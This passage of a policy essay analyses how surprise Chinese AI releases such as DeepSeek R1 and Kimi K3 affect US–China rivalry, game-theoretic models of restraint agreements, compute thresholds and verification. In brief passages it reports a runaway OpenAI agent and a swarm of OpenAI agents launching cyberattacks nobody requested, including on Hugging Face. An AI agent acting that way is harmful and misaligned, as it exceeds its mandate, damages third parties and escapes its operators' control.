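Supporters of restrictions argue in Just Security that Chinese models have consistently weak safeguards and are displacing American ones. Opponents reply that a ban would hold back American researchers while everyone else kept using the models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that attackers abroad could still download them, and that the model library Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a runaway OpenAI agent. The opponents have the better argument on security, at least for models with published weights. A ban would do more for American developers' sales than for security, which is why Axios' *The secret Trump administration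 battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that it could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The White House settled on defending open models in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that distilled on an industrial scale (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). In August the administration agreed a framework for checking frontier models before release, which expressly did not restrict open models after release. Officials were still separately negotiating limits on Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

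### Was K3 a surprise?

O'Brien reported that the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought K3 was very good but not another R1 moment, because it was roughly where he would have expected on the curve. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index that supports Mollick's view, since it places K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

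Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, disagreed. He wrote two days after the release that the gap had shrunk from six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). This looks too strong given the hacking tests, which came out five days later. But Gordon reports that many observers, including Amodei, were also surprised, as they had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for another six months. K3 could have surprised people even if it was on trend, because their expectations had fallen behind.

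### Which explanation fits

Cost alone is a poor explanation for which releases caused alarm. V3's stated training cost was public for a month without causing alarm. K3 caused more alarm than V4 and GLM-5.2, although it was the most expensive Chinese model yet and they were far cheaper to use. K3 cost three-tenths as much as Fable, whereas R1 had cost only about one twenty-seventh as much as o1. Cost may still help explain why investors reacted so much more strongly in January 2025, when they thought AI might need far fewer chips.

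The size of the remaining gap is a better explanation, since R1 and K3 had the shortest lags. But GLM-5.2 was nearly as close as K3, and chip shares reached a record six days after GLM-5.2's release. Also, when Sacks wrote his post, nobody had yet had time to measure K3's lag properly.

The explanation that best fits the pattern is that a release caused alarm when it took a first place that anyone could understand. R1's app topped Apple's US store and the model shared first place on Chatbot Arena, while K3 led the front-end coding ranking, which Sacks cited in his post. Mowshowitz complains that Axios declared America's lead erased based on Arena's results alone. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came second in a similar coding ranking, and already describes it as part of a pattern of "DeepSeek moments". Washington reacted far more strongly to K3 a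 month later, as status theory would predict, even though one place in a ranking is a tiny technical difference.

DeepSeek's app ranked first partly because the excitement brought it publicity. There are also so many AI rankings that Chinese models probably lead some of them without anyone in Washington noticing.

Existing political disputes probably affected what people demanded more than whether they were alarmed. K3 came out during an argument over approving models before release, so Sacks focused on that issue. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days after the US government had restricted Anthropic's best models, and objected in its announcement to frontier AI belonging to only a few people. This gave officials at least as good a political opening as K3 did, but their response was much smaller.

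V3 and R1 are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and released it 25 days later, and the same training cost was quoted for both. R1 added reasoning, and DeepSeek's free app showed users the model's steps, while OpenAI hid its own models' steps at the time. Mowshowitz thinks this made R1 seem better than it was, and that DeepSeek was lucky to release it just before several new American models. The cost figure alone can't explain the alarm over R1, because V3 had the same figure and didn't cause the same alarm. But the comparison can't show whether the visible reasoning or the timing made the difference, because many investors and officials were on holiday when V3 appeared and back at work for R1.

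The later releases are also not independent cases, since everyone involved remembered R1. Investors had seen Nvidia recover, and analysts quoted in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) expected demand for computing to keep rising despite K3. Nvidia's small loss may therefore reflect what investors had learned as much as anything about the model. Politicians and journalists seem to have become quicker to take alarm. Mowshowitz counts ten releases between R1 and K3 that might have become another DeepSeek moment. With only six cases in the tables and so many differences among them, it is hard to tell how much investors' familiarity with such releases reduced the market reaction to a model, or how much Washington's habit of looking for the next R1 increased the political alarm.

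## How a surprise breakthrough can break an agreement to hold back

A government that fears that every strong Chinese model is another R1 would be a nervous partner in any agreement to slow AI down. Suppose the United States and China had agreed in 2024 to limit the training of frontier models, and DeepSeek had then released R1. American officials would have had to decide whether the company had found a cheaper method within the rules or had broken them. DeepSeek could well have been innocent, since V3's training run was small enough to comply with most proposed limits, but the agreement might have collapsed anyway.

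### Restraint as an assurance game

In an assurance game, two players both do best by holding back together, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. These invented payoffs to one government have that shape, and the rival's are the same:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in this government's opinion, that the rival is secretly racing. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint is at least as good when

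4 − 4*p* ≥ 3 − *p*, which means *p* ≤ 1/3.

Say the government starts with *p* = 0.2, so it restrains. Then the rival announces a breakthrough that nobody expected. A cheat would produce such a surprise with probability 0.6 and an honest rival with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,

*p* = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43.

Restraint is now worth about 2.3 and racing about 2.6, so the government races, even if the rival has kept every promise. An honest rival can make the same calculation and see that the government now has a reason to race, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

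An inspection can repair the damage. If inspectors find nothing wrong with probability 0.9 when the rival is honest, and 0.3 when it is cheating, a clean report gives

*p* = (0.43 × 0.3) / (0.43 × 0.3 + 0.57 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2.

The surprise breakthrough tripled the odds of cheating, and the clean report cut them to a third. But the report only helps if it arrives before either side acts.

A longer record of compliance would also help. A government that began with *p* = 0.1 would reach only 0.25 after the same surprise and would keep holding back, though a second surprise would take it to 0.5. Nuclear non-proliferation seems to work similarly. In a 2022 article, Kaplow argues that each member is willing to comply only as long as others do, and that members use the regime's track record to judge whether others are complying. A new AI agreement would have no such record, so an early surprise would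 be especially dangerous.

Some researchers think the assurance game is too hopeful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game above becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Each side would then race even if it trusted the other to hold back, so only the threat of detection and a response can keep either side to the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends the assurance game, arguing that a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for everyone, including the winner. It concludes that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". That is right if both governments believe in the danger, but a government that expects to win safely is in a prisoner's dilemma.

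### Whether knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

The best-known model of an AI race implies that surprises like R1 are dangerous even without an agreement to break. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much teams mind a rival winning. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins.

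Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster (all figures are percentages):

| *μ* | Enmity *e* | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

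When everybody's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 1, a leader that learns its lead is 0.2 rather than 0.8 cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. R1 was this kind of news for American developers. The last row is an exception, because when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, teams are safer knowing everybody's capability than only their own.

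The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance that team 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × (score 1 − score 2))),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners buys little, so even close rivals stay careful. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because it stops states from wrongly believing that they are behind.

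It is unclear which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know what their effort will achieve. R1 fits that description, since o1 had already shown that reasoning training worked. But developers have repeatedly gained and lost leads of several months without any of them winning a lasting victory, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. They could become decisive if AI takes over most AI research.

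Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also use Sputnik as an example of a close rival's public success starting a dangerous race. The example is weaker than it looks, because the American policymakers they describe as surprised by the launch had had years of warning. In a plain-language summary of their paper, they warn readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### Why inspections can be hard to accept

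In the assurance game, a good inspection saves the agreement, but states have often refused inspections even when they had nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to be close enough to catch cheating but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side could use the information to attack or out-arm the other. No deal is possible if one side needs more monitoring for reassurance than the other can safely allow. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model and never requires perfect monitoring.

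Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

AI has several of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. It has both civilian and military uses, and data centres hold many secrets besides what inspectors want to check. An efficiency breakthrough worsens this trade-off, because the best proof that a developer trained a strong model cheaply is the method itself, which is what its rivals most want.

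An inspection would have required DeepSeek to disclose less new information than most developers, because it had already published much of its method. OpenAI would have had to disclose more, since it had kept o1's training secret. Open developers may therefore be easier to include in an agreement, even though their models are harder to recall.

### When a surprise shortens the time to respond

A surprise can also end an agreement even if no one suspects cheating, by showing that a rival could catch up faster than people had thought. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which one country is six months behind the other and might secretly restart. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the main example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because there is less left to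 learn as the gap closes, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, while a follower that kept pace through its own research alone would need only six.

The earlier dispute over whether DeepSeek depended on American models' outputs is largely a dispute about this percentage. In the model, it determines how long an agreement can last. Let *w* be the number of months the leader has to respond. To deter cheating, monitoring must produce

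*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

findings per month, where *m* is now the rate at which inspectors would catch a cheat, and 0.383 measures how tempting cheating is. With 12 months to respond, a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough. But monitoring costs money, and in the example neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

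Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. After 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to both countries, even though neither has advanced. That limit falls to 8 months if diffusion provides 61% of the follower's progress, and to 2.5 months if it provides 41%. With no diffusion, the agreement can't start at all. A release like R1 could persuade Washington to revise its estimate of diffusion's share within a week.

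Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though in its main example the leader could restart and still reach the most advanced AI first. The general point that time can be running out even while the gap between two countries stays stable is more secure.

### Compute thresholds and efficiency gains

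Most proposals for limiting AI rely on a compute threshold, as President Biden's 2023 order did. Governments can count chips and electricity much more easily than they can measure intelligence. But thresholds are weakest against the kind of surprise that DeepSeek produced, because they don't register gains in efficiency. V3's estimated training compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, compares with some of the main thresholds as follows:

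| Rule or proposal | Threshold | V3's compute as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties | 10²⁵ | 33% |
| US order of 2023, reporting (repealed) | 10²⁶ | 3% |
| Two treaty proposals, ban | 10²⁷ | 0.3% |
| One treaty proposal, ban | 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Proposal by researchers at MIRI, ban | 10²⁴ | 330% |

R1's reasoning training added only about 5% to the compute used to train V3, so R1 also stayed below the EU and US compute thresholds. The treaty limits come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, half of which set no numerical limit. Only the strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have stopped V3.

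According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the EU nor the US rule imposed any duty based on the computing a model uses while it answers. That leaves a gap for reasoning models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a general threshold of 10²⁶ and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That rule would have covered R1 but not V3, which matches the difference in their abilities. But developers could add reasoning to a smaller model, and officials would have to decide what counts as reasoning training.

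Whether a threshold should go up or down over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise it, because more and more models cross any fixed line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), some experts want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, while the AI Act allows updates but gives no formula for them.

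An agreement meant to keep AI below a dangerous level of ability has to lower its limit on training compute as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this gain ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ in 25 months at the slowest rate and in under seven months at the fastest.

Eventually the computing involved becomes too small to police. Scher and colleagues' proposal would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. A cluster of that size, running for a year at 40% of its rated speed, performs about 2 × 10²³ operations. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would need only that many in three and a half years at the slow rate, or in less than one year at the fast rate.

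A treaty could lower its threshold by a fixed fraction every year. This would account for average efficiency gains but not a sudden jump. If the threshold fell threefold in a year when efficiency improved tenfold, it would end the year more than three times too high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes letting regulators revise the threshold quickly, using tests of what models can do. That is better than a fixed formula, though regulators would often have to wait until somebody had built the surprising model. A lower threshold also means more sites to inspect, which brings back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

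Scher and colleagues would also prohibit dangerous AI research, including research into more efficient training. This addresses the cause of the problem, but a ban on research would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because developing a new idea takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

### Designs meant to survive a surprise

The easiest remedy is for officials to expect surprises. If they understood how quickly efficiency improves, they might put the chance of an honest breakthrough at 0.4 instead of 0.2. In the assurance game, the same surprise would raise *p* from 0.2 to only 0.27, and they would still hold back.

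States could also notify each other of breakthroughs before publishing them, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed to create in September 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Suppose an honest state reports four breakthroughs in five and a cheat two in five. A report then halves the odds of cheating, and *p* falls from 0.43 to 0.27. But a clever cheat would report everything, so a report is evidence of honesty only if inspectors can check it. A rival would also learn from the report which line of research works. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* welcomes this openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them, but companies that make their money from their methods are unlikely to agree.

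Joint capability testing would help when the facts don't justify the alarm. The US government's tests of V4, for example, showed a much wider gap than DeepSeek's own results had. But tests can't show whether a developer broke the rules to train a model. If they confirm that the gap is small, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that knowing this could make both sides more reckless.

An agreed waiting period, in which neither side reacts to a surprise for a month or two, gives inspectors time to do their work, but it also delays a side whose rival really is cheating. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay before the leader can restart shortens the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. Detecting cheating, waiting and restarting must all fit within the response time. If they take four, two and two months, the total of eight months is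 just short enough after one year of the pause but far too long after two. Waiting periods are therefore most useful early on, when the agreement has little track record and the most time to spare.

Review clauses give a frightened government an alternative to withdrawing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a new organisation use a fixed initial period to work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that other states would have time to respond to a newcomer who was just starting to build. It offers little protection against a surprise software breakthrough, which can happen without any construction. Finke also acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers who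 expect the limits to lapse will spend the last months preparing to race.

The most ambitious idea is to let either side lead by a set margin, say three months, without the other treating it as a breach, so that an ordinary surprise would not require a response. The margin has to be smaller than a decisive lead, and nobody knows how large that is. In Gan's version with two equal countries, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive, but an agreement can last about a year if a decisive lead is 12 months.

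Reserving a margin for the United States would raise a different problem. Friedman's critique of a proposed US–China slowdown, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment, while Washington would reject one that let China catch up. A country that cares about status would also find it hard to accept a treaty that guaranteed it second place. It would probably be easier to limit how quickly either side can pull ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verified agreements are more stable because they make it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

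Notification backed by inspections, with a short wait while the inspectors work, looks like the best of these designs. It addresses the danger in the assurance game that an honest breakthrough looks like cheating. It does little about a breakthrough that lets a rival catch up without cheating.

### Whether surprises could favour a deal

A surprise also shows both sides that a lead is hard to keep. A government that expects to win has little reason to negotiate, and R1 gave American leaders reason to doubt that they could stay far ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

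The assurance game can show how this might work. Racing against a racing rival paid 2. If a surprise convinced both governments that neither could win an all-out race, they might value it at only 1. Restraint would then be the better choice when

4(1 − *p*) ≥ 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, which means *p* ≤ 1/2.

The suspicion of 0.43 that ended the agreement earlier would no longer be enough to end it.

Other models suggest the opposite. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second makes rivals race however large the shared catastrophe might be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a moderately hostile country that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A surprise that closes the gap would then remove one reason for caution.

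The effect of a surprise breakthrough probably depends a good deal on its timing. Before an agreement exists, nobody can suspect the rival of breaking it, and the surprise can persuade an overconfident leader to negotiate. Once both sides have signed, the same surprise raises suspicion and shortens the time to respond. The effect also depends on what governments fear most. A close rival gives them a reason to slow down together if they mainly fear losing control of AI, but a reason to cut corners on safety if they think the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

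## What happened to AI restraint after the surprises of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China had no agreement to limit AI when R1 or Kimi K3 came out, but the releases could still weaken national rules, companies' own caution and the chances of a future deal. The timing of later decisions is weak evidence of whether they did. Governments rejected or loosened several AI rules in the year after R1, but in the months after K3, leading developers asked for help in slowing down, and the American and Chinese governments set up talks on AI risks. It is more useful to know whether the people who made each decision gave a Chinese model as a reason.

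| Decision | Effect on restraint | Chinese model among the stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| US and Britain refuse the Paris declaration, February 2025 | weaker | no |
| EU drops its AI liability proposal, February 2025 | weaker | no |
| Attempt to block US state AI laws, 2025 | weaker if it had passed | mostly China in general, but OpenAI named DeepSeek |
| EU proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, November 2025 | weaker | no |
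| AI employees' letter, July 2026 | stronger | no |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, September 2026 | stronger | no, though China limits the plan |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | slightly stronger | no |

### The Paris declaration and Vance's speech

On 11 February 2025, two weeks after Nvidia's record loss in market value, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, although both had signed a statement on AI safety at the first of these summits in 2023. The declaration listed principles and set no limits on training runs, so the refusal mattered mainly as a signal.

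In his speech that day, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, but did not mention DeepSeek. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out and ordered a new policy of American dominance three days later, so Vance was explaining a position the administration had taken before the alarm over DeepSeek. Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little about national security.

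### Rules that governments dropped, delayed or kept

In the same week, the European Commission dropped its 2022 AI liability proposal, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages in court. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers. Neither Vance's speech nor R1 is a likely cause, because the Commission had listed the withdrawal in its annual work programme, which officials take months to prepare.

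In November 2025 the Commission went further and proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies had also complained for years that regulation was holding them back. R1 may have made that complaint more persuasive, but the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, seven months after R1's release. If fear of DeepSeek had driven EU policy, the Commission would probably have delayed those duties first, because they apply to R1's European competitors.

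The clearest attempt to use DeepSeek against domestic rules took place in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, argued when announcing a hearing that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In March, OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in the same submission that warned about DeepSeek, and Google had also asked for federal rules to override state ones. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is much weaker than the ban would have been, because it cannot repeal a state's law.

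### Whether the race argument needed DeepSeek

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such proposals, that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. Abiri dates the belief's rise to 2022, well before R1, and gives many early examples. In 2023, Schumer warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for AI, and Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

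China had also loosened its rules before R1. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to make companies get a licence before offering any generative AI service, though they kept strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, since Chinese officials do not debate such choices in public.

According to Abiri, the case for sacrificing regulation assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the speed gained is worth the added danger. Abiri's argument against the first assumption is the strongest. It cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead of a few months is a poor reason to give up safety rules permanently. But the speed at which the gap closed also supports the case against restraint, because a country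 that slows down alone could lose a short lead just as fast. Popular tests can also understate the gap, as US government testers found with DeepSeek's V4.

For the second assumption, Abiri relies heavily on environmental law, where well-designed rules have sometimes made companies more inventive. It is uncertain whether that carries over to AI, because a rule that makes a developer test a finished model for three months delays the release by three months, however well designed the rule is.

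Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the Chinese government has been racing the United States to superintelligence. He worries that Americans who act as if it has been could start such a race. Anthropic took the opposite view in a May 2026 statement, arguing that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial advantage in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid "squandering" it by helping China catch up.

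These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chinese companies such as Moonshot are competing with American ones, and a Chinese lead could be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing was trying to win a race to superintelligence. But R1 was evidence only of a commercial race, which gives a government much less reason to reject a safety agreement than a military race would.

When people did name DeepSeek, they often asked for limits on China rather than fewer limits at home. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Amodei discussed his view that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He added that his company had been following DeepSeek for over a year. He thought the main news was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier.

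### Calls to slow down after K3

On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Moonshot announced K3, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff from Google.

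In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of companies competing with K3's developer signed a statement asking for a way to slow AI development. They were worried that AI would soon do AI research by itself and that progress would then outrun human control. Their statement doesn't mention K3 or China, but the signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They didn't promise to slow down themselves, but their request suggests that a rival's success doesn't always make people want to go faster.

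Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on Hugging Face. Days before the essay, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

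Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's. The third would require a way to verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

China did not prompt the plan, but it does limit how far the plan can go. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, a passage that Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*. Suppose the lead is *L* months and the Americans delay their own progress by *s* months. If Chinese developers are unaffected, the lead disappears when *s* = *L*. If a share *d* of Chinese progress comes from learning from American models, Chinese developers also slip by *d* × *s* months, and the longest affordable delay is

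*s* = *L* / (1 − *d*).

Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. With a lead of six months, roughly K3's estimated lag, the United States could delay for one year without falling behind only if at least half of Chinese progress comes from American models, and for two years only if at least three quarters does. The required shares are higher if there is less to copy as the gap closes, as in Gan's model of a pause. So K3 put pressure on restraint, because each month it took off the American lead reduced the time Amodei thought Americans could safely spend on precautions.

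This also explains why Amodei combined a slowdown with stricter limits on chips for China, which would lengthen the American lead. Chinese officials saw the combination as containment. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The complaint has some merit, as Friedman's critique of a US–China slowdown also suggests.

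Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions what a "lead" means, since one country might have the best model while the other has more factories and robots that use AI. He also warns that if American companies seemed close to an overwhelming advantage, Beijing might act against Taiwan or American interests before they gained it. A longer lead would then allow more time for safety work but make a conflict more likely.

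American critics attacked the plan for different reasons. Leavy (2026) opposed it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that companies were in a harmful race but objected to letting one of them design the rules, especially one that was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself. Karpf and Sacks both suspect Anthropic's motives, but Karpf wants more outside control of AI companies and Sacks wants less. Anthropic's competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the September proposal, which is some evidence that it was not only meant to protect Anthropic's position.

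In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he announced that Anthropic, one of K3's main competitors, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This restraint came four months after K3, but it was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

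### The US–China talks and the conflicting accounts of them

K3 did not prompt the talks between Washington and Beijing either. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May, two months before K3's release, that the two presidents had agreed to such a dialogue during Trump's visit to China. News that officials would meet in September, for the first AI talks of Trump's presidency, came out on 21 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That was five days after K3's release, so someone who did not know about the May agreement could easily have connected the two.

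Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. These commentators had an obvious reason to present the talks as a sign of Chinese strength, and the May date counts against their explanation.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House did not describe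 the channel as a way to give notice of breakthroughs.

Trump's officials also made clear that they wanted little from the talks. Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At the White House, Xi had urged keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

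Trump and Xi disagreed again over global AI regulation at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. Trump called AI "almost completely good" and promised to block "globalist regulation" of it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also stressed how far apart the two men were.

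Reports differ on what Trump and Xi agreed when they met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. China's foreign ministry said that both men called for cooperation, but it mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

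BigGo Finance is the weakest of these sources. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the truce's fate was left to a meeting in December. The "guardrails" may have been a loose description of what Bessent announced.

Bessent's own account was imprecise too. In one interview he applied the rule to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". The wording matters because a ban on AI making any military decision alone would rule out many automatic defences, while one on starting a major operation would change very little. The idea was not new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

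None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and his government had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the two presidents holding hands and hugging. Talks and competition evidently both continued after K3.

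### The nuclear test moratorium after Sputnik

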